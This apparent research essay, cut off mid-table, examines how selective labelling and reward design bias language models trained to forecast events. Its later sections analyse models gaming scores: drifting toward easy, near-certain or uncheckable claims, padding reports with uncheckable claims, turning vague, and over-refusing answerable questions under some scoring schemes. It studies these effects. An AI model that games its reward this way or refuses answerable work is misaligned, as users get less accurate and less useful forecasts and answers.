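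Even if the model has all the relevant information, some kinds of claims may have no recorded outcomes. If a trainer collects the data after a month, for example, the shares of true and false claims with a ten-year horizon that have resolved may both be zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so the training data don't constrain the model's answers about these claims. Its answers depend instead on its earlier training and on what it learned about other claims. It may extrapolate well, but we can't use the resolved claims to check.

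Both problems disappear if labels are missing at random, given what the model can see, and no kind of claim goes entirely unlabelled (positivity). Chen, Li and Mao (2025) show in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that a larger dataset can't replace these conditions. More cases give a more precise estimate of the error rate among labelled cases, which can still differ from the rate among all cases.

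The two problems need different remedies. If the true answer is 0.2 and selection has shifted it to 0.31, ten times as much data from the same source will only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.31. A trainer who knew that r₁/r₀ was 1.8 could divide the learned odds by 1.8 and recover the right answer, but estimating that ratio takes information about the claims that didn't resolve. When a kind of claim has no data at all, the trainer has no known error to correct, and needs either outcomes for that kind of claim or a good reason to think it resembles the others.

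### Why early answers are mostly yes

A question of the form "Will X happen by this date?", such as whether a company will go bankrupt by 2036, can resolve early only as yes. Consider 1,000 such questions about unrelated events, each with a five-year deadline and a 30% chance of yes. Suppose also that each event has a constant hazard, meaning that if it hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening in the next year is always the same. That yearly chance must be 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or about 6.9%, to give a 70% chance that the event doesn't happen within five years.

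| Years since the questions opened | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Share of yes among resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 133 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 193 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 248 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

All the noes arrive on the last day. Until then, more waiting brings more labels but doesn't make them any more representative.

Real datasets mix deadlines, which makes the effect harder to see. If a trainer adds 1,000 questions with a one-year deadline, each also with a 30% chance of yes, and collects the results after a year, the one-year questions contribute 300 yeses and 700 noes, and the five-year questions contribute 69 yeses. Of the 1,069 resolved questions, 369 (34.5%) are yeses, an excess of 4.5 points that the trainer could easily overlook.

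The average understates what a model might learn, because a model can use the deadlines. If it answers 0.345 to every question, its Brier score on the resolved questions is 0.226. If it answers 0.3 to the one-year questions and 1 to the five-year ones, its score improves to 0.196. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting with certainty that events with distant deadlines will happen. A model that learns this will be wrong by 70 percentage points on a new five-year question with a 30% chance of yes.

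The imbalance depends on how old the questions are. If a platform had opened 1,000 of these five-year questions every year for decades, 700 old questions would reach their deadlines and resolve no each year, and 30% of each year's resolutions would be yes. A young or fast-growing platform has few old questions, so it has few noes to offset the early yeses.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested the effect with a simulated forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Until the last deadline passed, the forecasts looked too low compared with the outcomes known so far. Conversely, a forecaster who puts every claim in the mixed example at 0.345 overestimates all of them but looks perfectly calibrated at the end of the first year.

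Lehmann then looked for the bias in real data, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had deadlines after that date, including whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 had happened. Including them raised the frequency of yes relative to forecasters' predictions by 1.47 percentage points, a small effect but about what one would expect from adding 35 certain yeses. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record. For a model, the average effect matters less than the 100% yes rate among resolved questions whose deadlines were still in the future.

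Some forecasts can't get a fair test for decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. It gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there. According to Lehmann, the survey's forecasts now seem too low overall, but areas that have had no large earthquake can't be scored as "no" until 2038.

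Polymarket shows how one event can create many early labels. The platform listed 63 markets on whether the United States would strike Iran, each with a different deadline in 2026. A week before the strike on February 28, 25 of them were still trading. As *Whether Is Not When* recounts, seven had deadlines before the strike and resolved no, and the strike resolved the other 18 as yes, including one with a deadline of December 31, ten months away. Someone who gathered training data on March 1 would have found 18 yeses, all from the same event. Without the strike, the December market would not yet have resolved.

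The bias toward yes doesn't make yes the most common answer. *Whether Is Not When* also reports that 74% of the yes-or-no markets settled on Polymarket by September 2026 resolved no. Most things people ask about don't happen by the deadline, and most Polymarket deadlines are short. Early yeses raise the share of yeses somewhat, but from a low base, so a trainer can't rule out the bias just because a dataset contains mostly noes.

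Some questions can resolve early only as no. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled it, but a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Early labels are therefore biased towards change, whether the wording makes change a yes or a no. A trainer who rewrote half the questions as "Will things stay as they are until this date?" could balance the yeses and noes, but the model would still learn that things always change before distant deadlines.

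### When the fact of resolution gives away the answer

Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040, and says the answer is already known. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could be sure of a no. Paleka and colleagues use this story to explain what they call logical leakage, where how a tester selected the questions reveals some of the answers.

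Two published benchmarks include questions that had resolved early and needed no forecasting. These made up at least 3.8% of the first benchmark, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 10% of the second, whose questions had resolved by August 2024. If that 10% all resolved yes, and 30% of the remaining questions did too, 37% of the second benchmark's questions would have resolved yes.

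A model can exploit the leak in a test only if it infers that the questions are old and guesses roughly when they were collected. Paleka and colleagues don't show that models do this. In training, no such inference is needed. If questions with distant deadlines more often resolve yes in the data, answers that follow the pattern score better, and training strengthens whatever produced them. Training on the same questions can therefore give a model a lasting bias, even if the leak only slightly inflates a test score.

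### Questions written from later news

Trainers who need more questions than the platforms provide often have a language model write them from news articles. If the articles were published after the events, it helps to read r₁ and r₀ more broadly, as the chances that a true claim and a false claim, respectively, enter the dataset with a label.

One question in a dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in the first days of November 2024. The answer is yes. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, and a sensible forecaster would have put the chance close to zero. Suppose the chance was one in 100,000, and the question was a million times more likely to enter the dataset if the event happened than if it didn't. Then q, the chance that the answer is yes given that the question is in the dataset,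 is about 0.91. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset consists of questions this specific, though they admit the judgment is subjective.

DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, was trained to predict the answers from the wording of the questions alone, without any news articles. Its test questions came from a later period than its training questions, and yes and no answers were balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time. DeBERTa's accuracy was over 80% on the questions written from news, compared with 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold.

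A model that old has no information about what happened in 2024, and it is too weak to do much forecasting. It might still have learned some legitimate patterns, such as that dramatic events are rare, but it could use those on Metaculus too, where it barely beat guessing. Most of its success on the questions written from news therefore probably comes from how people and programs wrote them. Writing the questions better reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On a version with four possible answers, where guessing is right 25% of the time, the classifier scored up to 80% on the original questions and 55% after Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions.

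Reporters rarely write about things staying the same, so news favours events that happened. They may cover schools closing in Nevada this week, but hardly any will write that schools in Washington are staying open. Adding a slightly altered copy of each question with the opposite answer partly fixes this, because a model can no longer succeed by always saying yes. But the copies are just as oddly specific as the originals, and the dataset builder chose the even split between yes and no, which may be far from how often such events happen.

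News coverage can also leave out an event's consequences. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a company shuts down and drops out of the news. Suppose 12 of 100 companies lose more than half their revenue in a year, ten of them because they shut down. A dataset written from later news might cover only the 90 survivors, 88 of which kept at least half their revenue. The model would learn that a company has a 98% chance of keeping at least half its revenue, when the true figure is 88%. Investors call this survivorship bias, because funds' past returns look better when failed funds have dropped out of the records. The same news coverage can therefore make a model expect too many dramatic events and too few of their effects.

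Open-ended questions avoid the excess of yes answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles, typically with a name or a place as the answer. But more than 40% of the questions they first selected contained the answer in their text. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on questions without the leaked answers improved it.

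Deleting the answer doesn't change which events the questions are about. One question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. The wording implies that parliament will confirm someone by then, and if parliament had postponed the vote, the question would probably not exist. Such questions can teach a model who is likely to win, but little about whether anyone will win by the deadline. This may help explain why training only on open-ended questions didn't improve the model's results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues had to add yes-or-no questions to the training data, and they acknowledge that relying on news skews which events their dataset covers.

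A program can also write questions from articles published before the outcome, as Turtel and colleagues do in *Future-as-Label*. The program then has no information about the outcome, so it can't favour events that happened. The selection happens later instead, during the search for answers.

### Keeping only questions that were due

Collectors can correct the early-yes effect by keeping a question only if its original deadline had passed when they collected the data. In the mixed example, a collector working after one year would drop all 1,000 five-year questions, including the 69 that had already resolved. That leaves the 1,000 one-year questions, of which 30% resolved yes, the correct share. On Polymarket, a collector working on March 1, 2026 would keep the market on a strike by February 28 and drop the one on a strike by December 31, although both had resolved.

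The rule works because someone set the deadline before the outcome was known, so true and false claims have the same chance of passing the filter. The collector must use the original deadline because a question that resolves early may also close early.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to a test set of 1,265 Polymarket questions. They explain that many questions ask whether something will happen before some date, so selecting only resolved ones could reveal information about the future. They list the rule among the extra precautions for the test set and don't mention it for the 10,000 Polymarket questions they used for training. The rule is at least as important for training data, because a clean test set measures a model's errors more fairly but doesn't stop the model from learning them.

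Lehmann says that the filter eliminates the bias, which is true of the timing bias in his simulation, where every event has a clear outcome by its deadline. But it leaves the collector with no five-year questions at all. The model no longer learns that distant events always happen, and it has no outcomes from which to learn how often they do. The only way to get those under this rule is to wait five years. (Methods for censored data can use the fact that an event hasn't happened *yet*, at the price of further assumptions.)

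The rule also doesn't help when a deadline passes and the outcome stays unknown. Suppose all 1,000 questions in a dataset are past their deadlines, the true answer to 300 of them is yes, and a program finds the answer for 95% of the yeses but only 80% of the noes. The resolved questions will then include 285 yeses and 560 noes, or 34% yes instead of 30%, which is almost as large an error as the one the filter removed. The question about the ministers' secret deal would also pass the filter once its deadline had gone by, although it could only resolve as yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend a stricter test that would exclude this question, because it requires that someone be able to confirm any possible answer by the collection date.

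The rule doesn't help with questions written after the event, because their deadlines are also set in hindsight. Chandak and colleagues have a model propose a resolution date for each question, then use the earlier of that date and the source article's publication date. Every question is therefore due by the time its article appears, so a filter on deadlines would keep them all.

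## How do today's training methods treat claims that have not resolved?

Most published systems that train language models on outcomes leave out unresolved claims. Some collect only questions whose answers are already known. Others write only questions that resolve within a day, or discard a question when a program can't find its answer. A few projects from 2026 do train on open questions, but they need a substitute for the missing outcome.

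### One training cycle

A training cycle starts with a question and a date on which the model has to forecast the answer. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and picked a random forecast date for each, between its opening and its scheduled close. The events were already over when training began, so the researchers gave the model only news headlines from before the forecast date. The events also have to be more recent than the model's original training data, or the model might remember what happened.

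The model then reasons through the question several times, ending each attempt with a probability. Suppose the question is whether two companies will announce a merger by the end of the month, and four attempts end in 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The resolver finds no merger. The reward is minus the Brier score, so the attempts receive −0.04, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.36, an average of −0.185. Subtracting the average leaves +0.145, +0.095, −0.065 and −0.175. The update makes the reasoning in the first two attempts more likely and that in the other two less likely, in proportion to those numbers. Turtel and colleagues went through their questions only once, in date order, because a model that saw old questions again started to learn the answers themselves.

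If the resolver finds no answer to a question, there are no rewards and no update, so the question has no effect on the model. The mathematics of these methods assumes that every training example resolves. *Future-as-Label*, for example, defines a training example as an event "guaranteed to resolve" by a certain time, which is true of its data only because the researchers discard events that don't resolve by then.

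The update can also introduce its own error. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), originally had one more step, which divided the numbers above by the spread of the rewards. In forecasting, this step distorts probabilities in the same way as selective labels. Suppose the right answer is 0.2 and all the attempts are close to it. A small change in the stated probability then changes the Brier score four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the rewards are four times as spread out when it happens. Dividing by the spread gives each yes a quarter of its proper weight relative to each no, as if true claims resolved a quarter as often as false ones. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, and training pushes the stated probability toward about 0.06 instead of 0.2.

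*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for questions with any number of possible answers. Turtel and colleagues had already seen the effect in practice. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 7.9% without it. Most later systems skip the division, which removes the algorithm's distortion but not the one from missing claims.

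### Where the unresolved questions go

Many systems start from a list of questions that have already resolved. Besides the 10,000 Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues used 100,000 that a language model had generated from news and similar sources. They aimed for questions that are hard to predict at first but easier to verify later.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) trained a model to search the web for its own evidence, using 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. Each forecast date was set 7 to 90 days before the question resolved, which brings back the early-yes problem in a new form. If a market on whether something will happen by December 31 resolves no, its forecast date falls in the last three months of the year. If it resolves yes in March, its forecast date is more than nine months before the deadline. So unless the dataset leaves out markets that resolved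 early, a deadline more than 90 days after the forecast date means that the answer is yes.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions it had generated, all with known outcomes. The questions were all about whether an event would happen before a given date. When such questions resolve early, the answer is mostly yes, and Mantic doesn't say whether it kept only questions that were past their deadlines.

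Mantic's design could still make some use of open questions. The model describes several scenarios for when the event will next happen and gives each a weight, and a tool then calculates the probability that the event happens before the deadline. If three months pass without the event, that is evidence against the scenarios in which it happens quickly, even though the question remains open. Mantic's training scores only the final yes or no, so it doesn't use this evidence.

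Systems that train on live events lose some of their questions. On average, lookups fail for 35.65% of *FutureWorld*'s 500 daily questions, so about 178 questions a day contribute nothing to training. Han and colleagues have the model attempt each question four times, with web searches, so roughly 700 finished forecasts go unused every day.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, a system that gathers news from 125 websites every day. It keeps a question only if the answer should arrive within a set time, one day in its live tests. Among otherwise equally suitable questions, it chooses the one with the earliest deadline. The researchers acknowledge that questions that take months to settle would make each round of training slow and costly. EvoForesight also looks for the kinds of question its model gets wrong and writes more of them. But it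 needs outcomes to find mistakes, so it can't detect whether the model is bad at ten-year forecasts.

*Future-as-Label* uses a separate language model to resolve the questions. Turtel and colleagues argue that this resolver's errors add noise but don't let the model in training influence its own rewards, because the resolver never sees the forecasts. This is true, but the errors can still be biased, since the resolver may find a yes more easily than a no.

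Chandak and colleagues avoid failed lookups because they draw their questions from news articles that already contain the answers. They drop questions earlier, when a second model checks the drafts. That model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question, and after further filters only 7% of the drafts remained. Their model, OpenForecaster, also learned from 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions. The researchers filtered the test set in a similar way, removing the 15% of 1,000 draft questions that a model with web search couldn't answer afterwards.

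| System | Questions | Horizon | Unresolved questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Depends on each question's dates | None in the data | Brier score 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 generated from news | Days to several weeks | Discarded | Brier score on Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179 |
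| Han and colleagues | 500 a day from 72 websites | One day | Discarded after one failed lookup | Three models improved over eight days |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | About 10,000 generated | Not stated | None in the data | Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 generated from news and 2,000 from Metaculus | At least a month after the latest news supplied | None in the data | Better Brier score than a model 15 times as large |
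| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | 7 to 90 days | None in the data | Brier score 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 from Polymarket, most with several forecast dates | Under three days to over two weeks | None in the data | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Generated daily from 125 websites | One day | Not written if due later | First for three weeks running on FutureX, a weekly forecasting test |

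The results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

### Getting more from scarce outcomes

One outcome can be used to score many forecasts. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast the same event on several dates, using only the news available on each date, and scored all the forecasts when the event resolved. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training examples. Compared with training on one date per event, it lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The method therefore helps most with the longest horizons in the data, but it can't go beyond them because every forecast still needs an event that has resolved.

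Another approach is to wait. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) describes a system that forecasts a series of numbers over a fixed period and stores each forecast until the period ends. If some of the values are missing by then, the system learns from the rest instead of discarding the whole forecast.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, all still open, and used the current market price as the label instead of an outcome. A price of 0.6 gives the model more information than a single yes-or-no outcome, which depends partly on luck.

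Levy used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 to test how much this luck matters. He treated each answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. In one run, a model trained on these replacements did almost as well as one trained on the real answers. In another run, which differed only in the random draws, its performance was closer to that of a model given no information about the answers.

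He concludes that prices work better than outcomes as labels, but the evidence for this is weak. In his experiment with resolved questions, he took the questions from other platforms and gave the model a different source of information, so the labels weren't the only difference. His best-known result is that a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the test measured how closely the forecasts matched market prices rather than outcomes. Prices also exist only for questions that someone has written precisely and others want to bet on. Training on prices therefore removes the wait for an outcome but keeps most of the selection that happens before it.

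*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, a system that learns from new evidence about open questions. It returns to the same question several times, compares its notes and writes short instructions for the next attempt, without changing the model's parameters. One question was about a figure on migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. Milkyway first forecast 35.20 because it relied on the wrong statistic. It then noted which source to use and finished at 5.24, while versions without these instructions ended at about 27.

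Milkyway was tested four times, on 28 to 35 questions each time. Between the first and last attempts, its scores improved by 9 to 13 points more than those of the same model forecasting repeatedly without the instructions. The instructions can be written without knowing the outcome, so the method could also be applied to claims that never resolve. But Wei and colleagues could score only questions that resolved, so nobody knows whether the instructions help with claims that don't.

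### What the improvements show

On 1,265 Polymarket questions, the 2025 method of Turtel and colleagues lowered its model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, averaging over seven sets of predictions. That was better than o1, one of the leading models of 2024, but well short of the market's 0.151. The questions included the highest temperature in London on a particular day and whether Southampton would win a football match.

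Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat every frontier model they tested, but its score of 0.254 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with market prices between 0.10 and 0.90, but the market scored 0.189 on them.

A lower Brier score doesn't always mean better judgment about individual events. *Future-as-Label* reports an improvement from 0.247 to 0.179. If 30% of the Metaculus questions in that test resolved yes, which is typical of the site, a model that always answered 0.3 would score 0.21. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from learning how often such questions resolve yes, and selective labels distort that rate.

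This explanation is less convincing for Mantic's model. Metaculus's baseline score is 0 for always answering 0.5 and 100 for perfect foresight. Always forecasting the previous tournament's yes rate would have scored 22.3, and the model scored 38.6 even before training. However, Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of that year. The model may have learned about some events in the test period from later training questions.

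There is also evidence that these models learn more than the quirks of their training questions. The model from *Future-as-Label* improved its Brier score by 27% on Metaculus questions, which people wrote independently, but by only 19% on questions from the program that generated its training data. OpenForecaster was the most accurate model in its comparison on 86 FutureX questions, and it beat some much larger models on 449 Metaculus questions. Models that had learned only the quirks of their training sets should have done worse on other people's questions. But all the test questions had resolved, so these results would not reveal a bias shared by all questions that resolve.

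Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster on unresolved questions with dates up to 2028. Nobody could check the answers, so the researchers checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. The main text reports a 44% improvement on one measure of inconsistency, based on how much a bettor could win for certain by exploiting the contradictions, and a 19% improvement on a second, statistical measure. The detailed table in the appendix gives only 15% and 4%. It also shows that the model got worse at the check on an event and its opposite, by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second. The 15% and 4% figures are safer to rely on because the table breaks them down by type of check.

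Even perfect consistency wouldn't rule out bias from selective labels. In the earlier example, a claim has a true probability of 0.2 and is 1.8 times as likely to resolve if true as if false, so the model learns 0.31. For the opposite claim, the true probability is 0.8 and the ratio is reversed, so the model learns 0.69. Both answers are wrong by 11 percentage points, but they are consistent because they add up to 1.

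Training on forecasting improved OpenForecaster's calibration on three tests that don't involve predicting the future: SimpleQA, which covers short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which use exam-style questions. The model seems to have learned more generally how confident to be in what it knows, which could make it more reliable on unresolved claims too. But exam questions have no deadlines, so they can't be used to check whether a model has learned that events with distant deadlines usually happen.

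### Nobody has compared the dropped questions with the rest

None of these projects appears to have published a comparison between the questions it dropped and the ones it kept, so it is impossible to tell whether the losses are harmless. The 35.65% of questions missing from *FutureWorld* might be much like the rest except that their answers arrive late, or their answers might be "no" far more often.

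Some of those answers are probably just late. *FutureWorld*'s benchmark allows an extra day for answers. When Wei and colleagues used it over five days in May 2026, 216 of about 250 questions (86%) had resolved, compared with 64% of the training questions. The benchmark contains other types of question, so the extra day may explain only part of the difference.

Comparing late answers with on-time ones would take little work, because *FutureWorld* already stores the questions and the model's forecasts. Suppose that 30% of the 322 questions with answers on a given day resolved yes. Someone could look up the other 178 again a week later. If all of them had answers by then and only 15% were yes, true claims would have been about 1.3 times as likely as false ones to resolve on time. If about 30% were yes, the late answers would be no cause for concern, at least on average. A person would need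 to investigate any questions that still had no answer, and could start with a sample of a few dozen.

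## Will a model drift towards short-term, easily checked claims?

A model can drift towards short-term, easily checked claims only if it chooses which claims to make. In most of the forecasting systems described so far, a program supplies each question and the model answers with a probability. Training can distort those probabilities, but it can't change what the questions are about. But an assistant writing a report on Japan's economy can choose between predicting next month's unemployment rate and predicting the effects of a new childcare subsidy, and a reward for accuracy can change which it picks. Which way the choice shifts depends mainly on how the trainer scores claims that haven't resolved.

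A model could also try to avoid answering a question. Turtel and colleagues designed their 2025 system so that the model could never gain by doing this. If a program couldn't find a probability in the model's response, the reward was −1, the same as for being certain and wrong.

Developers can cause a drift even when the model doesn't choose its questions. Questions that resolve quickly give feedback sooner, so developers have good reason to train and test on them, as *FutureWorld* does, and to keep whichever version of a model does best. After several rounds, the model may be very well suited to one-day questions even though nobody decided that those questions matter most.

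### The score for an unresolved claim

Suppose an assistant can put one of two claims in its report. The first is that unemployment will stay below 3% next month, and the assistant gives it a probability of 0.9. The second is that the childcare subsidy will raise the number of births, and the assistant gives it 0.7. Both probabilities are the best possible forecasts. Official figures will certainly settle the first claim, but the second has only a 0.2 chance of being settled before the trainer collects the data, whether or not it is true.

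If the reward is minus the Brier score, an honest forecast of p receives an average reward of −p(1 − p). That is −0.09 for the unemployment claim and −0.21 for the subsidy claim when it resolves. The subsidy claim doesn't resolve four times in five, and the trainer then has to give it some default score d. Its expected reward is therefore 0.2 × (−0.21) + 0.8d = −0.042 + 0.8d.

| Default score for unresolved claims | Unemployment claim | Subsidy claim | Training favours |
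|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.042 | Subsidy claim |
| −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.09 | Neither |
| −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.242 | Unemployment claim |

A default of 0 gives every unresolved claim the same score as a perfect prediction, because 0 is the best score a forecast can get. The model would drift towards claims that nobody can check, including vague ones and ones about the distant future. People usually worry about the opposite drift. A default of −0.25 gives an unresolved claim the same score as a forecast of 0.5, and the model would drift towards claims that resolve quickly.

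More generally, a claim gains from being checkable if the default is worse than −p(1 − p), its expected score when it resolves. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a default of −0.25 never penalizes checkable claims. Defaults between 0 and −0.25 have a mixed effect. At −0.06, claims with a probability above about 0.94 or below about 0.06 score better if they resolve, and the rest score better if they don't. A model trained with that default would learn to be vague unless it is nearly sure.

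Many trainers drop unresolved claims instead of scoring them. The subsidy claim then gets a score only when it resolves. That score is still lower than the unemployment claim's (−0.21 versus −0.09), but it enters training less often. A claim about 2036 gives no training signal. The model may still make such claims more or less often, because training on other claims changes the same parameters.

Dropping unresolved claims has a different effect if the trainer scores a whole report by averaging its claims' scores. Suppose two claims have resolved, with scores of −0.05 and −0.15, for an average of −0.10. Adding an unresolved claim leaves the average at −0.10, as if the new claim had also scored −0.10. The model can therefore add any number of uncheckable claims without penalty.

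Nobody seems to have tested these defaults on forecasts, but Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, ran a similar experiment with the answer "I don't know", which also gets a fixed score whatever the truth is. They trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Before training, Llama said "I don't know" to 6% of the questions and Qwen to 32.5%. When a right answer scored 1 and both wrong answers and "I don't know" scored 0, the models stopped saying it altogether. When wrong answers scored −1 instead, Llama said it to 53.6% of the questions and Qwen to 83.0%.

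Some of this caution was justified. Under the second scheme, an answer with a chance p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5. Before this training, Llama was right 38.7% of the time. But the models also stopped answering questions they could have got right. Llama answered 34.9% of questions correctly under the second scheme, compared with 56.3% under the first. Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". Refusals score above average in these groups, so the model learns to refuse before it learns which questions it can answer.

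In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that refusals almost disappeared when scored the same as errors. With the scores 1, 0 and −1, however, their versions of the two models declined to answer only about 25% and 52% of the questions in NaturalQuestions. In both studies, the direction of the change was the one expected from the scores, but its size depended on other details of the training.

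Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but it is harder to notice when a model has replaced "below 115 million by 2036" with "demographic pressures will persist". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which describes a way to make each claim only as specific as the evidence allows, warns that such methods could make a weak system look trustworthy just by making its claims vague. It recommends reporting both how specific the claims are and how many of them the evidence supports.

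### Why near-certain claims score well

The unemployment claim would score higher than the subsidy claim even if both always resolved (−0.09 against −0.21). Claims that are almost certain get the best Brier scores. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the sun rising tomorrow will score almost perfectly, even though nobody learns anything from the prediction.

This pull towards certainty is separate from the pull towards claims that resolve. Tomorrow's coin toss resolves quickly but is impossible to predict well. The claim that Japan will have more than 50 million inhabitants in December 2036 is almost certainly true, even though it will take ten years to resolve. But the near future is usually easier to predict, so a model that favours safe claims would probably make more short-term ones, even if the default score were changed.

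The usual reply is to reward the model for how much it improves on a reference forecast of the same claim, measured as the reference's Brier score minus the model's. If the reference gives b and the true probability is p, a model that reports p earns (b − p)² on average. Any sensible reference gives the sunrise about the same probability as the model does, so the model earns almost nothing on that claim. If the reference gives the subsidy claim 0.5 and the true probability is 0.7, the model earns 0.04 on average when the claim resolves.

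An honest probability still earns the best expected reward under this rule, because the model can't affect the reference's score. Scoring against the reference also removes a reason to make few claims. If a trainer adds up Brier penalties without a baseline, a report with ten honest claims at 0.9 has an expected score of −0.9, a report with one such claim has −0.09, and a blank page has 0. With the reference as a baseline, an extra honest claim never lowers the expected total.

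Each claim needs its own reference. The Metaculus baseline score, which Mantic used, compares every yes-or-no forecast with 0.5, so a confident forecast that the sun will rise would still get nearly the maximum score. Market prices make good references, but there is no market for a claim that a model has just written. A trainer could use an older model's probability instead, but the new model might then learn to pick subjects on which the older one is weak, even if those subjects interest no one.

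Baseline scoring also doesn't treat checkable and uncheckable claims equally. Suppose an unresolved claim scores 0, the same as matching the reference. If the model has the same advantage over the reference on two claims, one that always resolves might score 0.04 on average, while one that resolves one time in five would score only 0.008. The model would again drift towards claims that resolve, this time those on which it is more accurate than the reference.

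Common training algorithms already have a kind of baseline, because they compare each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same question. This works well when every attempt is about the same claim. But if the prompt is "write a forecast about Japan", one attempt might contain the unemployment claim and another the subsidy claim. Their expected rewards average −0.15, so the unemployment attempt is 0.06 above average and the subsidy attempt 0.06 below. Both forecasts were as good as they could be, but training makes the model more likely to choose the easier subject.

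### Workers who are paid for what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The burden on the worker depends only on total effort, and people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage alone, the worker has no reason to object to any division the employer asks for. With even a small bonus, each hour moved to the measured task brings more pay for the same effort, so the worker moves every hour. An employer who needs both tasks done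 does better to pay no bonus. One of the paper's examples is teachers, who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking if schools paid them according to test scores.

A report has limited space, just as a worker has limited hours. Suppose a report has room for ten claims, and each unresolved claim scores −0.25. Replacing a ten-year claim with an equally uncertain one about next month raises the expected reward and has no downside for the model. The theory predicts that the model will make this swap whenever it can, and that ten-year claims will disappear first from short reports, where space is tightest.

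The theory also suggests two remedies. An employer can weaken the bonus. Trainers often do something similar by adding a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to someone on a bonus and the rest to someone on a fixed wage. A developer could likewise train one model on supplied questions, where it can't choose easy claims, and have another write the reports.

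The comparison has limits. A worker on a fixed wage may care about doing the job well, whereas a model has habits from earlier training that later training can overwrite. A worker who spends an hour on one task has less time for the other, but a model that learns to reason better about next month might also reason better about the next decade.

### What happened when researchers rewarded accuracy

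The closest evidence on freely chosen claims comes from attempts to make models more factual. The model writes a long answer, a program splits it into claims and searches the web for evidence on each, and the reward depends on how many are supported. The share of claims that are supported is called precision. The model chooses which claims to make, but they are about things already known, so they can be checked in seconds.

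In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using about 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and picked the more helpful one. A win rate below 50% means that training made the answers less helpful.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
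|---|---|---|---|---|
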